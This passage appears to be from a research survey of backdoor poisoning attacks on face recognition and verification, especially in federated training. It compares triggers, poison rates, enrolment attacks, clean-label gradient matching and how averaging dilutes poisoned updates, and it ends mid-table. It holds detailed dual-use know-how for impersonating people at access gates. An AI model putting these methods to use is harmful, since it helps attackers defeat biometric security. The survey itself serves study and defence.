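| Effect of the trigger | Example | Component that errs |
|---|---|---|
| Any triggered face becomes one particular person | whoever wears the sunglasses passes as Anna | face model |
| One chosen person passes as another | Ben passes as Anna in the sunglasses, but nobody else does | face model |
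| One face matches everybody | Ben passes as whichever employee he claims to be | face model |
| The system misreads an attribute | sunglasses turn dark hair "blond" | attribute classifier |
| A face goes undetected | the system finds no face to compare | face detector |

Researchers call the first kind all-to-one and the second one-to-one. A one-to-one backdoor is source-specific, meaning its trigger works only on pictures of chosen people. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) covers the fourth kind in federated training, with a hair-colour classifier on CelebA. The fifth kind involves the detector, a separate network that finds the face in a picture before the face model computes an embedding. A missed face could help someone avoid a watchlist, but it would not open a gate, which requires a match.

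### From a label to a distance

When a face system picks from a fixed list of people, the attacker's target is a name on that list. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) gives a typical result from central training. The model had to recognise 1,595 people, and the attacker added 500 images with the trigger laid over the face. The model then gave the attacker's chosen output for 99.19% of triggered images and still classified 98.34% of clean images correctly. A second version, which required two triggers, succeeded on 99.95% of images with both and 1.2% of images with only one, so a person wearing just one of the two accessories would rarely set it off.

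A verification system checks whether a similarity score passes a threshold, rather than choosing from a list of names. In this example, the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.45, and Anna, Ben and Carl have stored references. The invented figures below show how similar Ben's picture is to each reference without a trigger, and with sunglasses as the trigger under a weak and a strong backdoor.

| Ben's picture | Anna | Ben | Carl | Fixed list: the highest wins | Ben claims to be Anna |
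|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.02 | Ben | rejected |
| Sunglasses, weak backdoor | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Anna | rejected |
| Sunglasses, strong backdoor | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Anna | accepted |

With the weak backdoor, the attack succeeds on the fixed list but fails in verification. The system will identify Ben as Anna from the list if his embedding is closer to hers than to anyone else's, but verification requires it to be within a set distance of hers. The same network and pictures can therefore produce an attack success rate of 100% on a fixed list and 0% in verification.

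The difficulty of the attack also depends greatly on which reference the attacker wants to match. It may be an ordinary picture of Anna, as in the table, or a picture of an insider who wore the sunglasses when registering. In the insider's case, the network only has to bring triggered faces close to one another. The attacker may also want to match everybody's reference at once. All three attacks produce a false match.

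### When both faces carry the trigger

Two recent studies of central training seem to disagree about whether ordinary poisoning works in verification. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks designed for fixed lists perform poorly on people outside the training set. It proposed a training loss that does work, in which one part preserves normal behaviour and another teaches the response to the trigger. *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) reached success rates of up to 100% just by adding poisoned images to the training set, without a special loss.

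The scale of training probably explains part of the difference. The conventional attacks that Voth and colleagues tested used classifiers trained on 5 to 100 people, too few to learn a good embedding. One such model, trained on 100 people with a hat as the trigger, rejected 41% of genuine LFW pairs without hats at a false accept rate of 0.1%, an error rate too high for deployment. Le Roux and colleagues started from finished networks trained on thousands of people and continued the training with poisoned data. Their attack was also easier because both faces in each test pair carried the trigger.

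The experiments covered five network designs, all trained with large-margin losses, a now common method that enforces a margin between different people. One trigger was a 15 by 15 pixel patch of random pixels in the corner of a 112 by 112 pixel face image. Another was a faint wave pattern over the whole face. When 5% of the training images were poisoned and given a false identity label, the networks matched nearly every pair of different people whose images carried the trigger. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, except in two cases where training failed.

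With the corner patch on one network, the attack still succeeded on at least 99.5% of pairs when only 0.05% of the images were poisoned. At 0.01%, the success rate fell to between 0.4% and 4.2%, depending on the benchmark. Training used batches of 1,024 images, so roughly every second batch contained a poisoned image at 0.05%, and roughly every tenth at 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that at the lower rate the network forgets the trigger between poisoned batches.

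*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes an attack that is meant to make any face pictured with a chosen object match one specific person, rather than another triggered face. The model was again trained centrally, on CASIA-WebFace with 1% of the images poisoned. The attack remained effective when people were photographed with real objects.

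### One face that matches everybody

The best-known attack of this kind is the master-key backdoor, which Guo and colleagues built in 2021. The trigger is the attacker's own face, so the attacker doesn't need to wear anything special. The poisoned system outputs "same person" whenever that face is one of the two it compares. The attacker does not have to choose a victim in advance and can impersonate people who enrol long after the attack. Guo and colleagues trained their system centrally on VGGFace2 and tested it on LFW and YouTube Faces. The attack's success rate was high even with about 1% of the training data poisoned.

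Le Roux and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in large-margin networks and largely failed. In their "master face" tests, only one of the two faces carried the trigger, and the success rate never exceeded 15.2%. Even that figure overstates the attack's success, because it comes from a benchmark that pairs frontal with profile views, on which the network got about 7% of ordinary decisions wrong. The same network reached 0.9% on LFW.

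Geometry explains why this target is so hard. Let $u$ be the embedding of the triggered face and $e_1,\dots,e_n$ the references of $n$ people it should match, all of length one. A match requires $u\cdot e_i\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Training pushes different people roughly to right angles. If the references are exactly at right angles, the squared similarities cannot add up to more than 1, so

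$$n\tau^2\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u\cdot e_i)^2\le 1,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad n\le\frac{1}{\tau^2}.$$

At a threshold of 0.45, one embedding can match at most four such people. To match more, the attacker has to crowd the references together. If $\bar c$ is the average similarity between the references of different people, the same kind of argument gives

$$\tau^2\le\bar c+\frac{1-\bar c}{n}.$$

For a large group, $\bar c$ must therefore be at least about 0.20. Crowding people that much brings strangers closer to the threshold and would tend to produce more false matches between them, which the operator could notice. This fits Le Roux and colleagues' observation that the highest master-face rates came from the networks that had learned least well.

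The master-key attack may escape this limit because Guo and colleagues targeted a Siamese network, which passes both images through the same layers before deciding whether they match. Such a system can learn how to compare faces instead of using a fixed cosine rule, and a learned comparison can match one face to everyone even if that face's embedding isn't close to everyone else's. If this explanation is right, the master-key result is weak evidence about systems that compare embeddings by cosine similarity, as most now do.

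In the failed master-face attacks, networks with false labels in their poisoned data still matched 95.5% to 100% of pairs when Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on both faces. Training had apparently moved the networks' representations of triggered faces close together, but could not move them close to those of everybody else's faces.

### From one component to the whole system

Besides the face model, a real system has a detector that finds the face and its landmarks (points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth), an alignment step that rotates and crops the picture, and a liveness check that rejects printed photographs and screens. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five face models into 20 pipelines and ran 15 attack cases. They calculated the share of attacks that get through the whole pipeline by multiplying three rates: the detector's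 precision on triggered faces, the share that pass the liveness check, and the share of the remaining pairs that the face model matches.

The table gives percentages for one of the 20 pipelines. Only the component named in the first column has a backdoor, and both faces in a pair carry the trigger.

| Backdoored component and trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
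| Face model, corner patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Face model, wave pattern | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Liveness check, glasses | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Liveness check, wave pattern | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Detector, wave pattern | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |

The corner patch fools the face model almost every time, but an uncompromised liveness check rejects four in five triggered images before they reach the model. The attack success rate measured on the face model alone can therefore be about five times the rate against the whole system.

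The most successful attack in the table leaves the face model untouched. The backdoored detector puts the landmarks in the wrong places when the trigger is present, and the alignment step then produces a warped face. The face model was not trained on such crops and computes similar embeddings for all of them, so different people match. Another backdoor made the detector find faces where there were none. With the wave pattern, up to 71.8% of those attacks survived the same pipeline. The study did not include a backdoor that hides a face from the detector.

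These figures come from digital images with the trigger added by software. To test a physical trigger, Le Roux and colleagues trained a face model to respond to a beige sticky note and photographed ten people holding one, nine times over two days. About 70% of the attacks survived the pipeline when both pictures came from the same day, but about 20% did when they came from different days. The lower figure is more relevant to building entry or border control, where people seldom enrol and return on the same day under the same light.

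### An attack at enrolment

An attacker without access to training can still attack the stored references. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, FIBA (Facial Identity Backdoor Attack). An insider, such as a student at a university with face-controlled doors, registers while wearing a specially designed printed patch. The system stores the resulting embedding as the insider's reference, and anyone who later wears the same patch can pass as the insider.

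FIBA works on a model with no backdoor because face models rely heavily on a small part of the face. Chen and colleagues covered different regions in 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people. Covering the eyes or nose made the two pictures in a pair much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. A patch over the eyes removes much of what distinguishes two people and gives both the same new features.

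Patches designed on one face model were tested on five others, at a threshold of 0.35. With patches designed on CelebA portraits, between 92% and 100% of wearers matched the insider, compared with under 1% of people without a patch. The five commercial services varied much more. Two accepted every digital test image that carried the patch, and one accepted only 18.55%. With printed patches worn at both enrolment and entry, the services accepted between 2 and 24 of 25 attempts.

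Chen and colleagues also tested three commercial devices with built-in liveness checks. Success rates ranged from 20% to 100%, and reached 100% on all three devices when the attacker also wore a face mask, which hid most of the rest of the attacker's face. Each attacker could adjust the patch up to three times, and there were only 25 attempts per device, so the exact rates are uncertain. The tests still show that a false match on a triggered face does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

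In their all-to-one tests, Le Roux and colleagues used a FIBA pattern as one of the triggers. An untouched face model matched 97.1% of the pairs that reached it with this pattern, and a deliberately poisoned one matched 97.9%, so the poisoning added almost nothing. It made a real difference for the small corner patch, where the match rate was 97.8% with false labels but 4.1% when the attacker poisoned images without changing their labels. A large accessory over the eyes therefore needs a control test on a clean model before its success counts as evidence of a backdoor.

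An attacker can also change a stored reference gradually. Some systems update a person's reference with each accepted picture, to keep up with ageing. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed that an attacker can exploit this by submitting a series of intermediate samples that move the reference until the system accepts the attacker as well as the real user. Neither attack involves a malicious update in federated training, so a defence that inspects or limits clients' updates would not stop them.

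### Aiming at an identity held by another client

Chen and colleagues regard training-stage backdoors as impractical because outsiders seldom have access to the training data. Federated learning weakens that objection, since every participant trains the model on its own data. Which components a client can attack depends on which ones the clients train together. In most federated face systems, clients train the embedding network together, so the detector and liveness attacks above would carry over only if they trained those components together too.

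A dishonest client can most easily target its own identity, because it then needs no class embedding except its own. Suppose Ben's phone trains on public photographs of strangers with sunglasses added, and labels them all as Ben. If the backdoor survives averaging, anyone in those sunglasses can pass as Ben and enter on his account. This is an inference from the central experiments, but it requires no new capability, and the insider version of the all-to-one attack has the strongest central evidence.

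A client that cannot change its labels is more limited. If the phone's software accepts only pictures of its owner, Ben can add the sunglasses to his own pictures but cannot present other people as himself. *WICKED ODDITIES* studies this kind of attacker in central training, where the attacker supplies data only for the target class and knows nothing about the other classes. The attack succeeded more often when the attacker chose carefully which images to poison. Le Roux and colleagues got very uneven results from poisoning without false labels, even with a poison rate of 30%. One network matched at most 7.3% of pairs with the corner patch, while another matched 92.2% of the pairs that reached it with the wave pattern.

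Ben can also try to impersonate Anna, though this looks harder because her pictures and class embedding are on another client. Plain FedAvg would send him her class embedding, but the later designs withhold it. He still receives the embedding network, so he can estimate her class embedding from a photograph, perhaps one from social media, and train the network to map triggered faces close to that estimate.

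The estimate does not have to be exact. Suppose the photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to Anna's stored reference, and the triggered faces have a similarity of 0.90 to the photograph. These correspond to angles of 36.9 and 25.8 degrees. In the worst case the angles add up to 62.7 degrees, which gives a similarity of 0.46 and still passes a threshold of 0.45. Keeping class embeddings private, or using secret codewords as FedUV does, thus protects Anna against a client that knows nothing about her, but probably not against one that has her picture.

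This argument is also an inference that no experiment on faces seems to have tested. The nearest evidence comes from federated training without labels, where there are no class embeddings to steal. *BAGEL* (2023) introduced backdoors to federated contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to related images. *EmInspector* (2024) is based on the observation that such backdoors draw the embeddings of all kinds of images towards those of the target class. The clients in that work trained on small pictures of objects. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), which is more general, also lists the shared encoder in federated learning as a point of attack. These results make it plausible that example pictures can replace a class embedding as the target, but they do not show how close the embedding of a triggered face would come to that of one particular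 person among thousands.

Several features of federated face training could weaken the attack. The network changes every round, so Anna's embedding may move after Ben has aimed at it. If Ben takes part only once, later training may erase the trigger, much as Le Roux and colleagues saw when poisoned batches became rare. The server's spreading step in FedAwS and FedFace offers limited protection because it acts only on class embeddings. It would push Ben's class embedding away from Anna's if he placed it there, but the triggered pictures have no class embedding of their own, so the server does not directly push them away from her.

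### Tests on federated verification

The hardest target is a person who enrols after training and of whom the attacker has no picture. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) offers one approach from voice recognition. Attacks designed for a fixed list of users do not transfer directly to a system whose users were absent from training, so the paper's method, which uses central training, divides the training speakers into clusters and plants a different trigger for each. The attacker later tries the triggers in turn, hoping that the new user's voice lies close to one of the clusters. The geometric limit on a single embedding still applies, but several triggers can cover several regions of the embedding space.

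Two studies apply backdoor attacks to federated speaker recognition. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Towards Federated Automatic Speaker Verification* (2024) concerns voice-based unlocking. It notes that uneven data across clients makes the attack generalise less well, but reports better results than earlier attacks. *Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2024) notes that conventional attacks mainly target systems that identify a speaker from a list, and that there is little work on voice backdoors of any kind.

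No published study appears to have tested a triggered backdoor on federated face verification of people outside the training set. The federated experiments on faces concern other tasks. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), for example, used VGGFace2 with a fixed list of people and tried to make the model mistake one person for another in every picture, which is label flipping rather than a triggered backdoor. The same gap exists in central training, where Unnervik's doctoral thesis on backdoors in face recognition (2024) found that detection work gave little or no consideration to systems that must handle strangers.

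Fixed-list results from federated training cannot fill this gap, because a face can be the closest match on the list with a similarity of 0.30 and still be rejected at a gate that requires 0.45. A direct test would set the threshold on clean pairs, use people absent from every client's data, and report how often a triggered face matches an ordinary reference and how often it matches a triggered one. It would also need to report the match rate for the same accessory on a model trained without the attacker, since FIBA shows that this rate can be high.

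## Triggers in face images

An attacker has to get the trigger into the picture, keep people from noticing it and make it work on most attempts. These aims conflict, because a bright patch that works almost every time looks odd, and a faint change to the whole picture often fails. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below used centralised training and a fixed list of people.

### What is special about faces

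Alignment puts the eyes in about the same place in every picture, so sunglasses cover nearly the same pixels each time and are easy for a network to learn. Objects at the edge of the face work less well. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing various accessories and found that earrings were by far the least effective trigger. When they used software to move the earrings to the middle of the face, attack success rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses down to the neck cut success from 99% to 81%.

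Triggers off the face also reduce the model's accuracy on clean pictures. On another network, a bandana at the neck still triggered the backdoor 95% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 64%, compared with 94% when the bandana was on the face. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the network makes little use of the neck and instead links facial features in the poisoned pictures to the target. It then assigns the target's label to clean pictures with similar features.

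*MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) describes three further difficulties for an attacker. People notice even small changes to a face. Pictures of one person vary so much in lighting, pose and expression that a network may ignore a faint trigger. Faces also resemble one another, so recognition depends on fine distinctions that poisoned data can disturb.

Honest users also wear glasses, hats and masks, so a trigger of this kind can appear when no attacker is present. This hardly ever happens with a pixel patch.

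### Patches and faint patterns

The simplest trigger is a small patch of fixed pixels that software adds to the image. A faint pattern spread over the whole image is harder to see. Both normally require the attacker to edit the image file after the camera has taken it, which is possible with an uploaded profile picture but difficult at a guarded door. A patch in the corner of the crop is especially hard to reproduce physically, because it would have to stay suspended beside the person's head and move with it.

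Sun and colleagues compared several triggers on two face collections, poisoning 10% of the training images. They used 62 people with 72 pictures each from PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, and 270 people with 500 pictures each from VGGFace2. The results are percentages averaged over three networks.

| Trigger | PubFig: attack success | PubFig: clean accuracy | VGGFace2: attack success | VGGFace2: clean accuracy |
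|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unattacked model | – | 89.02 | – | 98.71 |
| Small patch | 100.00 | 87.02 | 99.56 | 98.34 |
| Second image blended in | 100.00 | 87.48 | 100.00 | 98.43 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 23.58 | 80.72 | 99.88 | 98.34 |
| Hidden pattern, different for each picture | 58.06 | 69.20 | 100.00 | 76.89 |
| Faint wave, labels left correct | 11.06 | 85.76 | 49.04 | 98.30 |
| Artificial reflection, labels left correct | 24.99 | 85.40 | 68.08 | 98.27 |
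| Make-up | 96.03 | 89.39 | 99.83 | 98.35 |

The patch and the blended image work on both collections, but they are the easiest to see. Warping fails on the small collection and succeeds on the large one, probably because the network needs many examples to learn such a subtle trigger. The hidden pattern lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points on both collections, enough for an operator to notice. The two attacks that keep the correct labels are at a disadvantage because they can alter only pictures of the target, who accounts for one in 62 pictures in the PubFig test.

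### Worn accessories

The camera captures an accessory along with the face, so the attacker does not have to edit the image file. But the accessory must still work as a trigger under changes that a digital patch never undergoes. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) simulates five of these changes while training the backdoor: camera angle, distance from the camera, head rotation, brightness and image noise.

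Wenger and colleagues tested how well accessories work as triggers when an attacker controls only part of the data. They combined pictures of their ten volunteers with pictures of 65 public figures, and let the attacker poison a quarter of the volunteers' pictures by labelling them as one of the public figures. The attack succeeded in 100% of attempts with sunglasses, 99% with a filled-in face tattoo, 98% with a bandana, 97% with a tattoo outline, 85% with coloured dots and 68% with white tape. Clean accuracy was at least 99% with every trigger except the tape. In a further test with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana still worked more than 95% of the time.

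An attacker can add the trigger object to photographs with software instead of photographing people wearing it. Models trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or a bandana responded about as well to the real objects. A dishonest client in federated learning could therefore poison the photographs it already has without taking new ones.

Wenger and colleagues rated each object's stealth by their own judgement of how likely it was to raise suspicion. They counted sunglasses, bandanas and earrings as stealthy, and stickers and face tattoos as conspicuous. However, a bandana that looks ordinary in the street could attract attention at passport control, where staff may ask travellers to remove it. Everyday accessories are also limited in number, so a defender can search a trained model for triggers that use them. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition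 Networks* describes a method that included the right accessory in its top five candidates 74% of the time.

### Expressions and photo filters

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) tested changes to the face itself as triggers, because a border guard can ask a traveller to take off sunglasses but is less likely to object to a smile. The first set of triggers used filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app, to change the whole face. The second used natural expressions in unedited photographs.

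The filter experiment used a network trained on ten celebrities from VGGFace2, with a backdoor that only one chosen person could use. Stealth was measured with an image hash, which reduces a picture to 64 bits describing its broad structure. The similarity score is the share of bits that match between the original and the filtered picture. The table gives percentages with 15% of the images poisoned.

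| Filter | Pixels changed | Hash similarity | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old age | 88.37 | 93.75 | 85.00 | 90.35 |
| Young age | 78.72 | 96.87 | 94.73 | 93.40 |
| Make-up | 79.92 | 96.87 | 68.42 | 93.40 |
| Smile | 77.73 | 93.75 | 89.47 | 90.48 |

A filter can change most of the pixels while leaving the hash almost the same. Purple sunglasses give a lower hash similarity, 84.37%, and two different photographs of the same person have a similarity of only 53.12%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But hash similarity is a weak measure of stealth, because a moderator checking a profile picture has no original to compare it with and judges only whether the picture looks normal.

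The attack success rates are less precise than they look. The number of triggered test pictures was probably very small, since 94.73% corresponds to 18 successes out of 19 and 85% to 17 out of 20.

To test natural expressions as triggers, Sarkar and colleagues used ten people from CelebA and tried to make anyone with the chosen expression pass as the target. The poison rates were 33% and 50%, which appear to be shares of the target's training pictures rather than of the whole training set.

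| Expression | Attack success at 33% | Attack success at 50% | Clean accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 70 | 90 | 94 |
| Raised eyebrows | 40 | 70 | 86 |
| Narrowed eyes | 70 | 60 | 94 |
| Slightly open mouth | 30 | 80 | 96 |

Each success rate comes from ten triggered pictures, so a single picture changes the rate by ten percentage points. For nine successes out of ten, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The results show that a network can learn a facial expression as a trigger, but the samples are too small to show which expression works best.

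Clean accuracy also misses an important weakness of this attack, which is that ordinary smiles can trigger the backdoor. The clean pictures showed people without the trigger expression, so an honest employee who smiled and was mistaken for the target would count as a success for the attacker rather than an error. In real use, smiling users would probably reveal the backdoor within a day.

### Eyebrows, beards and make-up

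An attacker can also hide the trigger in a part of the face that varies naturally. *Backdoors hidden in facial features* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called BHF2, which puts the trigger inside masks shaped like eyebrows and beards. A second version, BHF2N, uses an AI tool to blend the change into the face more naturally. BHF2 reached success rates of up to 100% on two recognition models, DeepID1 and VGGFace, while lowering clean accuracy by as little as 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points.

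Its stealth scores are also high. The trigger changed as few as 0.16% of the pixels, and similarity to the original picture reached 98.82% on a structural measure and 98.19% on an image hash. These are all best results, and the least visible trigger may not have been the most successful. A guard is less likely to notice a painted eyebrow or a false beard than purple sunglasses, but the physical version would have to match the digital one closely.

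MakeupAttack uses make-up spread over the face as its trigger. A generative network copies the make-up from a reference photograph onto a picture of someone else while keeping that person recognisable.

1. Sun and colleagues train the generator on photographs of people with and without make-up.
2. They apply make-up to some of the training pictures, label these as the target, and start training the face model.
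3. At intervals they adjust the generator so that the face model's embeddings of made-up faces move closer to its embeddings of the target. They then replace the poisoned pictures with new ones.
4. At test time they use a single make-up style, the one chosen most often during training.

During training, the method picks the reference photograph that best suits each face. The poisoned pictures are therefore not all changed in the same way, which makes them harder for a detector to group together. On PubFig, updating the generator raised attack success only slightly, from 95.41% to 96.03%, but raised clean accuracy from 85.09% to 89.39%. This clean accuracy is slightly higher than the unattacked model's, though chance could explain the difference.

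The evidence that MakeupAttack is stealthy consists mainly of example pictures and tests against detectors, so its visibility cannot be compared numerically with that of FaceHack or BHF2. The make-up in the test images was also digital. A person wearing real cosmetics would have to reproduce the style closely enough to activate the backdoor in whatever light is available.

### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

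Most of these attacks mislabel the poisoned pictures. For example, a picture of Ben in sunglasses is labelled "Anna", the target. Anyone who compares the pictures with their labels can find the mismatch. Clean-label poisoning avoids mismatches by altering only pictures of Anna, which keep their correct labels.

An attacker can try to make a model mistake one person (the source) for another (the target) whenever the source wears sunglasses. The obvious way is to add correctly labelled pictures of the target in sunglasses to the training data. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested this on five pairs of people in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, with poisoned pictures making up 10% of the target's images. The attack succeeded 81.5% of the time for one pair and never for the other four. In the successful pair, the target seems to have worn eyeglasses that resembled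 the trigger. Even without poisoned pictures, the model mistook that pair's source in sunglasses for the target 26.2% of the time.

Their main attack does not show the sunglasses in the training data at all. It adds faint noise to ordinary pictures of Anna, calculated so that training on them has the same effect as training on Ben in sunglasses with Anna's label. Let $g_{\text{poison}}$ be the gradient, or direction of parameter change, that the altered pictures of Anna produce, and $g_{\text{attack}}$ the one that would make the model call Ben in sunglasses "Anna". The noise minimises

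$$1-\frac{g_{\text{poison}}\cdot g_{\text{attack}}}{\|g_{\text{poison}}\|\,\|g_{\text{attack}}\|},$$

which is zero when both gradients point the same way. The attacker has to know the network's design and have photographs of Ben wearing the trigger, which is easy if Ben is the attacker.

Dao and colleagues photographed ten volunteers and started from a network pretrained on VGGFace2. When they altered 10% of the target's pictures, changing each colour value by up to 16 of 255 levels, attacks using sunglasses as the trigger succeeded at least 97.8% of the time for all five pairs. With a limit of 8 levels, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. The next table shows how seven accessories performed on two pairs at the 8-level limit, in per cent.

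| Accessory | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 71.1 | 97.8 |
| Face mask | 93.7 | 58.5 |
| Hat | 62.8 | 19.7 |
| Sunglasses | 46.6 | 25.3 |
| Sticker | 0.0 | 65.1 |
| Earrings | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| Headband | 8.3 | 0.0 |

No accessory works best for everyone. Success seems to depend on whether the accessory hides the source's distinguishing features and whether it resembles some feature of the target. Success rates also vary greatly between runs. For the second pair, sunglasses averaged 51.4% in another set of runs with the same stated settings.

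The pictures of Anna in this data are correctly labelled and none shows the trigger, so neither checking labels nor searching for a suspicious accessory will find the poison. An inspector would have to notice the noise, which left visible marks in the original version. A smoother form of noise reduced the typical change from about 8 levels to under 4 and, on one pair, raised attack success from 51.9% to 97.8%.

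Correct labels on the poisoned pictures matter less in federated learning, because nobody outside the client sees its pictures. They would help an attacker whose device checks the label, or one who slips altered photographs to an honest client. But the altered pictures have to be of Anna. If Anna's phone is the only client that trains her class embedding, Ben would have to get the pictures onto her phone to carry out this attack.

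### When honest users wear the trigger

Suppose $N$ honest people use the system each day, a share $p$ of them wear the trigger object, and the backdoor fires for a share $r$ of these wearers. The expected number of accidental activations per day is

$$E=N\,p\,r,$$

and if users behave independently, the chance of a day without any is $(1-pr)^N$.

Dao and colleagues measured $r$, which they call the suspicion rate, for a backdoor meant to work only when one particular person wears sunglasses. The backdoor also activated for 13.9% of pictures of other people wearing them. They reduced this to 2.5%, with no loss of attack success, by designing the noise so that other wearers are still identified correctly. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical office with 500 entries a day, where 2% of people arrive in the trigger sunglasses. The 95% in the first row is also assumed.

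| Backdoor | Rate among honest wearers | Accidental activations per day | Chance of a day with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for anyone in the sunglasses | 95% | 9.5 | below 0.1% |
| Meant for one person | 13.9% | 1.4 | 25% |
| Meant for one person, with the correction | 2.5% | 0.25 | 78% |

A backdoor that works for anyone would fire about 190 times in a month of 20 working days, even if the attacker never used it. For this reason, Dao and colleagues consider such backdoors of little use with physical triggers.

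The share $p$ has to include people who wear something similar to the trigger. Wenger and colleagues tried 26 other accessories on models with a bandana backdoor, and more than half of them activated it over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were among the accessories that activated it most often. If a tenth of the 500 people wore such objects and half of them set off the backdoor, there would be 25 accidental activations a day.

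Sunglasses were a more specific trigger at first, and only one of 15 other pairs activated the backdoor. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in the clean training pictures, so the model had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. After Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. An attacker can use the same effect deliberately by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects. Adding such pictures of five other bandanas greatly reduced false activations but did not eliminate them.

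In federated learning, honest clients may help the attacker by training on correctly labelled pictures of people in ordinary glasses, which would make a sunglasses backdoor more specific and so harder to discover. If they also have pictures of people in the exact trigger sunglasses, however, training on those would weaken the backdoor. The attacker's best trigger is therefore probably a rare object that resembles common ones, though no experiment on federated face recognition seems to have tested this.

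Who notices an accidental activation depends on the task. In closed-set identification, the system may identify an employee in sunglasses as Anna. If both have access, the door opens and the error appears only in the log, perhaps as Anna arriving twice. In verification, the same employee claims her own identity, but the backdoor moves her embedding away from her reference and the system rejects her. She notices immediately, although she and the guard may well blame the sunglasses for hiding her eyes. When the task is to label hair colour in a photo collection, a wrong label may not bother anyone.

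The operator could also notice a drop in clean accuracy, but only if the test pictures include wearers. In the office example, the first backdoor would lower accuracy by at most 1.9 points. With 500 test pictures and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about one point, so the drop would be easy to miss. Measuring accuracy on wearers alone would show the problem much more clearly, since the model would misidentify nearly all of them. In federated learning, the server would have to ask the clients to run this test.

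### Which triggers researchers have tried in federated training

Federated backdoor experiments usually use pixel patches as triggers, mostly on images of objects and digits. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues listed physical triggers as a direction for future research and suggested combining them with digital ones. Researchers have since tested sunglasses and face masks in different colours as triggers, but on a model that classifies hair colour, not one that recognises people.

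Researchers have also tested faint whole-image triggers in federated training, though not on faces. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses digits and small pictures of objects, among other images. The dishonest clients take part normally until the shared model has nearly finished training. They then use the model to compute a faint pattern for each class that makes pictures look more typical of that class to the model. They average their patterns, add them to their own pictures of the same class without changing the labels, and continue training. At test time, adding the "frog" pattern to a picture of a car should make the model classify it as a frog.

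The most successful pattern reached a success rate of nearly 95% on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 16 of 255 levels. However, most patterns needed about 30 of the 100 clients to be dishonest before their success rates levelled off. That proportion might be conceivable in a small consortium but not among millions of phones. Because the patterns are computed to mislead the model before any poisoning, they may partly work as adversarial examples. Separating this effect from that of the backdoor would require a test on an unpoisoned model, as with the eye patches in FIBA.

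There appear to be no published tests of expressions, altered eyebrows and beards, transferred make-up or clean-label accessories as face triggers in federated learning. Make-up may be the easiest of these to adapt. MakeupAttack requires repeated access to the face model during the model's training, which a client that joins many rounds has but an outsider usually does not. However, a phone with a few dozen pictures of its owner would have far less data than even the smaller of the two MakeupAttack experiments, which used 4,464 images.

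## How a poisoned update reaches the shared model

If a dishonest client trains on photos of strangers in sunglasses, all labelled as Ben, its local model will contain the backdoor. The server then averages this model with those from honest clients, which may remove most of the backdoor, and the honest clients' training in later rounds may remove the rest. The experiments below test ways to keep the backdoor in the shared model. All of them used federated training, but none used faces. Their models sorted pictures of objects, traffic signs or handwritten characters into fixed classes, or worked with text.

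### Dilution and forgetting

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in every round, and one of them is dishonest. It trains a backdoored model $X$ and sends the update $X-w_t$, while the nine honest clients send $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_9$. FedAvg gives

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{10}(X-w_t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_k ,$$

so only a tenth of the attacker's change reaches the shared model. A tenth of the change does not produce a tenth of the attack success, and it may produce none. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that one ordinary poisoned update failed to plant a backdoor at all.

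The attacker can try again in the next round, but by then honest training may have undone part of the change. As a simplified example, let the backdoor depend on a single parameter that is 0 in the clean model and 1 in the attacker's. During local training, each honest client moves this parameter a share $p$ of the way back to 0. If its value is $v$ before a round, its value afterwards is

$$v'=0.1+0.9\,(1-p)\,v .$$

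The table starts from a clean model. For the last column, the attacker leaves and an honest client takes its place.

| Honest clients move the parameter back by | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Eventually | Rounds until at least half the change is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
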